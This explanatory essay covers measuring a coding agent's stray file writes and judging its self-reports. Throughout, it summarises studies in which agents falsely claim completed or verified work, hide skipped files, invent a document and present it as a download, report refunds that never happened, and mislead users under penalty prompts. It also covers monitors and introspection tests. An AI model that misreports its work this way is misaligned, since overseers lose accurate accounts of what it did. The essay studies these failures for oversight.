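The company's filter flagged 110 of Thursday's sessions, and by midnight reviewers have decided on 50 of them. In machine learning terms, the filter's flag is a prediction and the reviewer's decision is the correct label. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls the wait for the label *verification latency* and treats it as infinite if the label never arrives. Most unflagged sessions never get a label because nobody reads them.

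Reviewers confirmed 12 of those 50, or 24%, compared with 20 of 110, or 18%, on Monday. The increase may reflect an improvement in the filter, but the 24% covers only the decisions made so far. If the time a decision takes is unrelated to its outcome, the only problem with the 24% is the small sample. But if reviewers confirm obvious cases quickly and spend longer on doubtful ones, the 24% is too high and will fall as the other decisions come in.

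Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels until the labels arrive. Suppose the filter gives ten of the 60 undecided sessions a 60% chance of being real cases and the other 50 a 10% chance. Their method adds 6 + 5 = 11 expected cases to the 12 confirmed ones, for a total of 23. Unlike the count of confirmed cases, this total would rise on a day when so many sessions were flagged that the reviewers slowed down.

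The probabilities have to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the sessions rated at 60% turn out to be real cases. If only 30% did, the undecided sessions would add 8 cases instead of 11. Prati and de Faria show that this calibration error causes the bias in the estimate. They tested their methods on artificial data and four real datasets. In some of the real settings, the correction recovered the model's sensitivity, but it only partly corrected specificity and precision.

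The most accurate German model used positive tests, which arrived before the final record, to estimate how many people would go to hospital, while the others relied on hospital reports alone. It overestimated hospitalizations in January 2022 because a smaller share of people infected with the new Omicron variant went to hospital. An edited system prompt could cause a similar error in estimates based on the coding agent's filter, by changing the share of flags that are real cases.

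### Estimates made without any new labels

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several ways to estimate a model's performance when no recent labels exist. One is *importance weighting*, which gives old labelled examples more weight if they resemble today's inputs. Another estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, using a relationship fitted on old labelled data. These methods commonly assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs may change but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not.

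In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, while cases and non-cases each look the same as before. Suppose 1,000 of the coding agent's 10,000 daily sessions normally use a build script, and reviewers eventually confirm a stray write in 1.1% of those sessions and 0.1% of the rest. That makes 11 + 9 = 20 cases a day. Today 1,020 sessions use a build script.

Under covariate shift, customers have asked for more builds, and the owner should expect 20.2 cases. Under label shift, the agent strays more often, and the extra build scripts are a result. Since 55% of cases normally involve a build script, compared with about 10% of other sessions, it would take about 64 cases to bring the number of build-script sessions to 1,020. That number varies by about 30 a day by chance, so the 64 would be nearly worthless as an estimate. Even with perfect data, though, the two assumptions would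 give different answers.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this. Old labelled data and new unlabelled data can fit covariate shift and label shift equally well, so a method that is right under one will be wrong under the other. To choose between them, the owner needs outside knowledge or some fresh labels.

If there were 64 cases, about 35 of the 1,020 build-script sessions, or 3.5%, would contain one. Finding no cases in a random sample of 90 of those sessions would be fairly strong evidence against that explanation.

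### Corrections to AI incident databases

Public counts of AI incidents are also delayed, often for longer. Reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). The *Apps and Summaries* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, charts the gap between each incident and its first report. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) plots the database's yearly totals with a warning that the figures for past years keep changing. Readers of either chart have to make any correction for delays themselves.

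Because some incidents are reported late, a recent fall in such charts may not be real, but the delay can't explain a rise. Booth (2026) reports that the database had more incidents for the ten months to October 2025 than for all of 2024. Late reports will probably widen that gap, although greater use of AI or more press attention could explain it.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the database's counts with a nowcast. For 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day, and they corrected only the latest four months. Their method does not account for delays that change over time, which they leave to future work. The same weakness caused the errors in Saxony.

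They also compared the self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires companies to file within ten days. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, so delay was not the main reason for the mismatch. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions.

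A nowcast estimates how many incidents the database will eventually contain, but many collisions will apparently never be added. *Scheming in the wild* argues that news-based databases are especially likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even where a database counts some incidents too often.

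## Checking an agent's report of its own work

Reviewers can take almost two days to confirm a case, but the coding agent writes a report as soon as each session ends. A typical report might read: "Fixed the date bug and updated two tests. All tests pass. I changed files only in the assigned repository." If that last sentence were reliable, the owner could count Thursday's cases from these reports at midnight, without a nowcast.

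The report is still a selective record of the past. The model writes it from whatever is left in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When a session gets too long, the harness may drop old tool results or replace them with a summary. Suppose the agent changes a shared settings file outside the repository at step 12 of 300, and the harness later condenses the first 100 steps to "set up the environment and fixed the build". The summary is true but omits the file's path, and nothing else left in the context window shows that the agent wrote outside the repository. The report can therefore be wrong even if the model has no tendency to mislead.

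Delegation can lose information in the same way, because the main agent may receive only a sub-agent's answer and not the steps behind it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this problem in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of the model's tests and risks. The model can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them.

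### What reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their tool calls in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Most of this gap is due to length, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But it leaves a reader with little information about what the agent did. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action in the session, its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20 against the log.

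A report that omits some of the agent's actions is a weak warning sign. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code than in other sessions.

The study also tested whether reports drift toward the agent's original plan. The researchers reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then found the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, or LCS:

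drift toward the plan = LCS(report, plan)/length of report − LCS(report, log)/length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write to it and run the tests. It then reads, writes, reads and writes again, but it reports that it read, wrote and ran the tests. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

Across 2,327 sessions the median drift was zero, so the typical report was no closer to the plan than to what the agent did. But drift was higher the further the agent had departed from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This relationship barely weakened when the researchers controlled for log length, which could explain some of it because a short log can match both the plan and the report poorly. The measure is crude, with six types of action and about four claims per report, and it doesn't show that the reports were false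 or why they drifted.

In almost every session, the coding agent plans to work in the assigned repository. If it also tends to report what it planned instead of what it did, its reports are least likely to include the departures from the plan the owner is looking for.

### How often reports claim too much

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the records of the work. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Many unfaithful claims appeared in reports of real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the developer's pull request used. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production when the service,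 though healthy, was still running the older version.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used a much narrower definition, counting only cases in which an agent marked its work as verified without a relevant check after the final change. It covered two groups of 510 coding runs. A single AI assistant with access to the overall results reviewed the records, so the counts are less reliable than those of independent human reviewers would be.

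Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The test counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. The agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, and a small context window can't explain this because all the files fitted in each model's window. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs, made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap in 213, and admitted the gap in 152.

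Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% in runs that covered every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked agents' claims against a database in a study of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. An agent might tell a traveller that $686 had been refunded to their card when the database had no record of the refund. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks made impossible by breaking tools or removing files. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

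In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and then audited 61 of their final reports. One report described improvements the agent had made in a later version of a file, but the delivered version was identical to the one the agent had started with.

The next table gives the rates. They differ partly because each study divided by something different.

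| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | All sampled reports | 37% |
| *Knowing When to Stop* | Unsupported claims of verification | All runs in each group | 4% and 6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review, or silence about the gap | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Advani | False claims of success | Failed airline and retail tasks | 45% to 48% |
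| Guo and colleagues | Failure to open a file left unreported | Tasks with a broken file reader | 27.5% to 97.5%, by model |
| Wang, Qian and colleagues | Reports contradicted by the record | Reports claiming completion | 23% (9 of 40) |

A small experiment that one person published on a forum had a more extreme result. Two models made 160 attempts at four simple browser tasks. The agent failed but reported success in 91 of the attempts and reported failure in none of them, although five hit the step limit without any conclusion. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, and four tasks are too few to generalise from. When the experimenter ended a login session partway through, one of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, so agents may report obvious failures more often than subtle ones.

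### Why training can favour reports of success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is training that rewards apparent completion. On easy tasks, an agent that claims to have finished usually has. Harder tasks take more effort to finish, but claiming to have finished them is just as easy. Suppose a grader gives one point for work that looks complete, 0.3 for an honest account of partial work and nothing for a false claim that it catches. An agent that hasn't finished then scores more on average by claiming success than by reporting honestly if the grader catches fewer than 70% of false claims.

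The study didn't test this explanation, but there is some evidence for it elsewhere. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make the predictions more accurate.

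OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The problem evidently persisted. In the file-review tests, the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that change, gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

Developers' own tests can give a more favourable picture. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file-review tests, Fable 5 gave a misleading account in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. The tests measure different things, so a good score for code summaries doesn't establish that a model will disclose an unfinished review. Anthropic also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was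 unsure of.

Instructions, as well as training, can affect how honestly an agent reports its work. In one task in *DecepEval* (2026), an agent given a neutral prompt truthfully reported that it had not delivered the code. When the prompt warned of a penalty for admitting that the code was unmodified, the agent misled the user. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents under pressure in 477 scenarios and found that deceptive reports were concentrated in those with orders from an authority or corrupted tools and files. If one of the coding company's customers adds "this must be finished by five o'clock" to every task, the agent's reports to that customer may be less reliable than its reports to others.

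### What a report is worth as evidence

Most of the rates in the table measure either what agents report after failures or how many of their claims are false. To judge a report from a new session, the owner needs to know how often the agent gives the same report after bad sessions and how often it does so after clean ones.

Suppose the agent reports that it stayed in its repository after 97% of clean sessions and 80% of sessions with a stray write. After the rest, it reports writing somewhere else. This includes some clean sessions because the agent mentions temporary files, which the owner doesn't count as stray writes. With the corrected estimate of 29 cases in 10,000 sessions, a day's sessions would break down as follows:

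| Agent's report | Sessions with a stray write | Clean sessions | Chance of a stray write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the repository | 23 | 9,672 | 0.24% |
| Wrote outside it | 6 | 299 | 1.9% |
| All sessions | 29 | 9,971 | 0.29% |

The reassuring report lowers the chance of a stray write only from 0.29% to 0.24%. An admission raises it to about 1.9%. The same calculation is often easier with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

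odds after the report = odds before × (share of bad sessions with this report / share of clean sessions with this report)

The ratio in brackets is 0.80/0.97, or 0.82, for the reassuring report and 0.20/0.03, or 6.7, for the admission. If the system prompt told the agent to end every report with "I stayed in the repository", the ratio would be 1 and the sentence would carry no information. Real agents' reports are sometimes uninformative in the same way. Advani also studied AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in simulated apps, and found that two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, whether or not they had succeeded.

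The file-review tests provide real data for a rough calculation of this kind. Agents covered every file in 32% of runs. Even if they claimed a complete review in all of those runs, only 366 of their 775 claims of a complete review, or 47%, would have been true. Because 47% is higher than 32%, the claim would be some evidence of a complete review, but it would still be false in more than half of cases.

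Agents' admissions of incomplete or failed work seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. In the AgentSWE audit, the records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 reports, up to about 13% of such admissions could be wrong. In the file-review tests, runs that admitted a gap missed 77% of the planted defects, so the admission was a good reason to distrust the review. An agent also has less to gain from a false admission than from a false claim of completion if its training rewards success.

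For the coding company, reading the 305 sessions with admissions would turn up about six stray writes, compared with about one in 305 random sessions. The owner could reasonably send every admission to a reviewer. But 23 of the 29 cases would be in the 9,695 sessions with reassuring reports, so counting admissions can't replace searching the log.

The owner also has to measure the 97% and the 80%. Last month's 200 confirmed cases could supply the second figure. If the agent gave a reassuring report in 160 of them, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 85%, and the chance of a stray write after an admission would be between about 1.4% and 2.5%. However, the company's filter reads whole transcripts, including the report at the end. If an admission makes the filter more likely to flag a session, the confirmed cases will contain too many admissions, and the agent will look more candid than it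 is. The owner could avoid this bias by using cases found by comparing file writes in the operating system's record. An admission also adds little evidence to a flag that it triggered.

A *confession* is a separate account of anything the agent did against its instructions. A developer can reward its accuracy separately from the task's result, so that an agent with a poor result is not penalized for admitting it. The value of a confession depends on the same two rates. If the agent confessed after 90% of bad sessions and 1% of clean ones, the company would receive about 126 confessions a day, of which 26 (21%) would be real, slightly better than the 18% for the filter's flags. These figures are hypothetical, and the company would have to test the agent's confessions on sessions whose outcome it already knew. Confessions would be useless if the model learned to confess to harmless mistakes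 in every session.

### Comparing the claim with the result

Another AI system can check a report by comparing it with the log. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 2,356 claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Part of the improvement came from telling the checker which kinds of error to look for.

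Other attempts have gone badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to match claims to actions. It labelled 67% of a sample of 99 claims as supported, while people reading the same logs accepted only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's labels. One claim that people rejected was "All tests pass", from a session where the agent had searched through test files but never run a test.

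Advani tested whether AI judges could tell an agent's false claims of success from true ones. The best judge scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany false claims did much better. When each could flag 10% of conversations, the program found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. However, the program worked much less well on a kind of customer service that it had not seen in training. The judges were older models than the one behind Yang and colleagues' checker, so current models may not do as badly.

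All of these checkers depend on the agent's text or log, so they can't detect an event that appears in neither. The owner can check more directly by looking at the files, accounts or services that the work was supposed to change. If the agent reports that it pushed a fix, the owner can look for that exact commit in the pull request. If it reports a deployment, the owner can query the service for the version that is running, because a "healthy" status may describe the old version. If it reports a refund, the owner can check the payment account.

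In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check and change the state of their own device, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. Advani hypothesizes that independent checks discourage such claims, but telecom was the only setting of this kind in the study and had just 15 false claims.

To check for stray writes, the coding company could run a program outside the agent's control that records a hash of every file the agent can reach outside its repository. The program would run before each session and again after the agent's last action. A different hash points to a changed file, whatever the agent reports. Temporary files would need an exception, and if two sessions share a disk, the company would need the operating system's record to tell which one made the change. The comparison would miss files the agent changed and then restored, and anything it did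 on another company's server.

The check has to test the specific claim the agent made. A file with the right name in the downloads folder doesn't prove that the agent downloaded it, since some agents in Guo and colleagues' tests had invented the contents. The owner would need to compare the file with the original. An entry marked "completed" can also be misleading. In one AgentSWE test, an agent reported it had applied a change exactly once, but the records showed that it had never applied the change locally, and a file that should have arrived was still missing.

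An agent's report can contain false statements even when its result is correct. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes one test in which all 122 of the agents' final labels were right, but 16 of the responses misreported facts.

In another AgentSWE run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. If the coding company uses tests to confirm a report, it should therefore run them on the delivered files, after the agent has stopped changing them.

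## Weighing what a model says about its own states and habits

The owner can check a report of finished work against the files. But the owner might also ask the coding agent whether it is about to write outside its repository, whether it usually stays inside, which version it is, and which folders it can reach. The agent answers within seconds and in the present tense, but its information may be months old.

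| Answer | What would make it true | Where it may come from | Age of that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am considering an edit to the shared file" | The model's computation as it answers | That computation, or a plausible guess | Seconds at best |
| "I normally stay in my repository" | Recent sessions of the current configuration | Training, or instructions on how to behave | Often months |
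| "I am version 4.2 and can't reach the internet" | The current configuration | Training, the system prompt or the list of tools | As old as whichever one the model relied on |

The coding agent starts each session with no memory of the others, so it can't answer the question about its habits by counting, as the owner would.

### What the system is

A developer can train a model to give its own name, or put the name in the system prompt. When the model then gives the right name, this shows only that the developer did so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) makes the same point about a model that correctly says it is a transformer, the usual design for language models. The model can give that answer because of its training, without examining its own structure.

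Without such help, a model has to rely on text that people mostly wrote about other systems before it existed. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) sorts the resulting mistakes into types. Some models give the wrong name or developer, some claim abilities that belong to another model, and some send users to another service's documentation, typically because their training data contained many references to popular services. Developers also often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model may pick up the older one's identity along with its skills.

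Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to provoke such mistakes in 16 models. They hid questions about the model's name, developer and country in stories, pictures and unrelated puzzles, and asked up to three follow-up questions if the model avoided answering. Individual models directly claimed a false identity in anywhere from 0% to 82% of conversations. The rate also changed quickly between versions, falling from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their identity, but they did not test this.

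These rates don't apply to a plain "Which model are you?" Krishna and Jain expect models to answer that question adequately, but they didn't measure it. The experiment does show that a model can change its account of its identity under pressure, so an outsider who gets a chatbot to "admit" to being a competitor's model has learned little about which model it is.

A correct-sounding answer is the bigger problem for the coding agent's owner. Suppose the company switched to a new model on Wednesday but left the line "You are version 4.2" in the system prompt. The agent would probably keep calling itself version 4.2, and anyone who sorted sessions by that answer would group two configurations together. The owner can check where the answer comes from by changing the line to "You are version 9.9" in a test copy. If the agent then calls itself version 9.9, it is repeating the prompt. The serving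 software's record of which model it loaded is a better source.

An agent can also be wrong about its own limits. The list of tools in its context shows what the harness offers, but an administrator may have withdrawn a credential an hour ago or opened a network route that the prompt doesn't mention. The agent can't learn of either change until it tries something that depends on it.

### What it usually does

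In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared what models say they usually do with what they did. They had 18 models each carry out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a simulated user, repeating each task three times. An AI judge that couldn't see which model produced a run classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour, including how often the agent searched the web and how it responded to criticism. On a sample of runs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human readers 84% of the time.

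The researchers then asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each aspect, repeating each question ten times with the options in varying order. They told the models to answer according to their typical behaviour rather than what an ideal assistant would do. Some of the most common answers were far from the truth.

| Behaviour | Chosen in the questionnaire | Observed in the tasks |
|---|---|---|
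| Gives one conclusion and acknowledges its uncertainty | 100% | 31.3% |
| Explains that requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Admits its own mistake when a user points out a problem | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first substantive answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Does no web searches | 77.9% | 47.7% |
| Applies the user's requirements in some later answers but not others | 67.9% | 27.4% |

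Admitting mistakes was the most common self-description for all 14 models (one had a tie), but the most common behaviour for only one of them. The first four rows look like a description of a good assistant, but in the last row the models claimed a fault more often than they showed it. The owner therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that they always make the model look better than it is. Song and colleagues also treat the flattering pattern as an interpretation they made afterwards, and their comparison does not prove it.

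On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the 23 aspects. Choosing options at random would have matched on 33.3%, so the answers carried some information. The best result was 69.6%, for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the worst was 34.8%, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model could describe itself better than chance just by knowing how AI assistants generally behave. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's self-description with the behaviour of the 13 others. The average match was 48.7%, which was 2.2 percentage points lower than the match with the model's own behaviour. That difference is about half of one aspect out of 23. Seven models' self-descriptions matched their own behaviour better than that of the others, six matched it worse and one matched both equally well.

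Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception. Its answers matched its own behaviour on 13 of the 23 aspects and other models' behaviour on about 7. This may reflect self-knowledge, but with 23 questions and 14 models, a few large differences could also arise by chance.

The researchers also compared the full spread of answers with the full spread of behaviour, using a score of 1 for identical spreads and 0 for no overlap:

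similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares for each option)

The self-reports averaged 0.479, which is worse than the 0.581 expected from random choice. A model can score below chance even when it correctly names its most common behaviour, because its answers can badly misrepresent how often it does anything else. Suppose a model does one thing in 60% of tasks and another in 40%, but always gives the first as its answer. Its similarity score is 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6, while answering by coin flip would score 0.9.

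The coding agent stays in its repository in about 99.7% of sessions, so its statement "I normally stay in my repository" is true. The statement would still be true if the agent strayed ten times as often. Even if the agent answered correctly a hundred times, its answers could not be used to estimate the rate of stray writes.

A model's habits also depend on its configuration. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to ask questions both before and after its first answer, the share of judgments that found it doing so rose from 6.3% to 52.7%. The questionnaire ran under a different system prompt from the tasks, so strictly speaking the model answered under one configuration about its habits under another. The coding agent's owner should at least question it with the same prompt and tools it uses for its work.

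Observing the agent may not take much more work than asking it. In 80% of comparisons, a profile built from only nine of the 86 tasks was closest to the same model's profile from the other 77. A modest number of tasks can therefore reveal a good deal about common habits, but measuring something that happens in 0.3% of sessions would take far more.

### What is happening inside it now

A model's answer about its present state is harder to check because there is no file to compare it with. Researchers get around this by creating the state themselves. A language model represents the text it processes as lists of numbers called *activations*. In *concept injection*, researchers add a known pattern to these numbers and ask the model whether it notices the change.

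Lindsey's study, which Anthropic first released in 2025, tests whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey records the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The model is then told that researchers may inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detects one. A response counts as a success only if the model says yes, names the concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the word. Otherwise, the model could infer the injection from noticing that it had started talking about bread.

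At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes. The same injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no.

In one failure, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

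A yes in this experiment is much better evidence than a no. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a yes multiplies the odds of an injection by 0.20/0.03, or 6.7. A no multiplies them by 0.80/0.97, or 0.82, so it is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. These happen to be the same ratios as for the coding agent's admissions and reassurances about stray writes.

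Later studies disagree about how far the ability extends. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found it in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, again with no false alarms on the main version of the question. It traced part of the mechanism to features inside the network that respond to the injection and suppress others that would otherwise produce a "no". The unmodified model's "no" was partly a product of its training, since removing its learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%.

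Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a much more negative result from eight open models. He altered part of each model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked whether anything had changed. He asked the same thing in sham runs, where he had altered nothing. A model that always claims to notice a change gets every altered run right and every sham run wrong, so it scores no better than chance.

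None of the eight models did better than chance. Ferrara measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, counting ties as half. It came to 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' activations contained information that their answers didn't reveal. A simple classifier that read the activations directly could tell altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another.

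The two results are compatible. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion weights, while Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion. He also made different kinds of changes and asked about them in a different way. He leaves the question open for larger models.

The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's self-reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked models about injections made earlier in a conversation. Background text about introspection lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, but raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that results depended heavily on the prompt, although some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

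The title of that paper refers to another limit, which is that a model may detect that something is odd without being able to identify it. Ferrara describes a related criticism by Singh and colleagues, who found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they were reading. On this view, a model that reports an injected thought has noticed an anomaly, much as it might notice an out-of-place sentence in a text. Such a report could still be useful as an alarm, but it would be much weaker support for a detailed account of what the model is thinking or why.

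### What guided an earlier action

Suppose the coding agent changes a shared settings file, and the owner then asks whether that file belongs to its repository. The agent correctly answers no. This answer doesn't show that the agent knew the file was outside its repository when it made the change.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why that doesn't follow. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They also asked it separate questions about the same positions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In a set of 33 positions chosen for studying failures, it answered 93.9% of the questions about walls correctly.

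In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked, correctly said that direction was blocked. The researchers ran the question separately from the decision, so the question may have prompted the model to use information that it hadn't used when it chose its move. Three cases from one model in one maze can't show how common this is, but they do show that a correct answer afterwards doesn't establish what guided the action.

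The same caution applies to an innocent explanation. If the agent says it thought the settings file was part of its task, that may be a plausible story it put together after being asked. Ferrara notes that psychologists have found similar behaviour in people, who can fail to notice that someone has swapped the result of their choice and may give plausible but invented accounts of their mental processes.

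Some evidence suggests that a model's answers about its intentions draw partly on its earlier internal states, not just on the text of the conversation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. But it hadn't written the word in either case, so the injection led it to claim an intention it never had.

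This is a reason for the owner to ask the coding agent about a stray write within the same session, while the full context is still there. If the owner asks the next day and gives the agent only a summary, or asks a newer version of the model, the model answering can't consult the states that preceded the write. It can only interpret the record, as another reader could.

### Whether reasoning text names the cause

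Many models write out reasoning before they act, so this text exists before anyone asks them about the action. It can still leave out a factor that changed what the model did. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is included, the hint probably changed the answer, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

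According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), work from 2023 used examples in which the correct option always came first, and models followed that pattern. In other experiments with hints planted in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. These early results show that a sensible-looking explanation can omit the real cause, but they don't establish how often this happens with current agents.

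The coding company could run its own version. It picks 100 tasks that the agent could solve either in its own repository or by editing a shared file, and runs each task with and without a comment saying that other teams usually edit the shared file directly. If the agent edits the shared file in 2 tasks without the comment and 32 with it, the comment caused about 30 of the edits. If the reasoning mentions the comment in 12 of the 32 cases, the cause appears in the reasoning for at most 12 of those 30 edits, or 40%. A reviewer who looked for causes only in the reasoning would miss the comment's effect on at least 60% of them.

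In this test, a model can mention a hint without having relied on it, so a mention doesn't prove that the explanation is right. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning text would also leave out a complicated plan, because a model can easily follow a one-line hint without further thought but may find a complicated plan hard to carry out unless it writes some of it down.

In a newer and different kind of test, Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning about the maze and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify the sentence where the written reasoning settled on the final move. In 99.87% of these, the model's preferred move had stopped changing before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Some of what reads like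 deliberation therefore came after the model's choice had stabilised.

But the written reasoning did affect the model's choice of move. When the researchers combined the prompt for one position with reasoning from another, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made from the position in the prompt. Adding a single sentence that endorsed the model's second choice changed its preference in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases.

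A model's reasoning text can strongly affect what the model does and still be an incomplete account of why. If the coding agent writes that it is going to edit a shared file, its owner has good reason to stop and check before it does. But the owner can't assume that nothing is leading the agent to edit the file just because the text doesn't mention it.

### Making the answers more useful

The best case for self-reports starts from the finding that models often contain information they don't report, and that training can get them to report it. This case doesn't require the answers of today's untrained models to be reliable. Ferrara ran the same test on a model trained to report such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The alterations were of the kind it had been trained to report, but the specific patterns were not in its training data. In *Mechanisms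 of Introspective Awareness*, a small trained adjustment raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points for concepts it had not been trained on, without increasing false alarms.

Both successes involve artificial changes that the researchers made and could therefore label. Nobody has equivalent labels for whether a model is planning to mislead a user, so it is much harder to train a model to report this honestly or to check whether the training worked. Lindsey also warns that better introspection might make a model better at deception.

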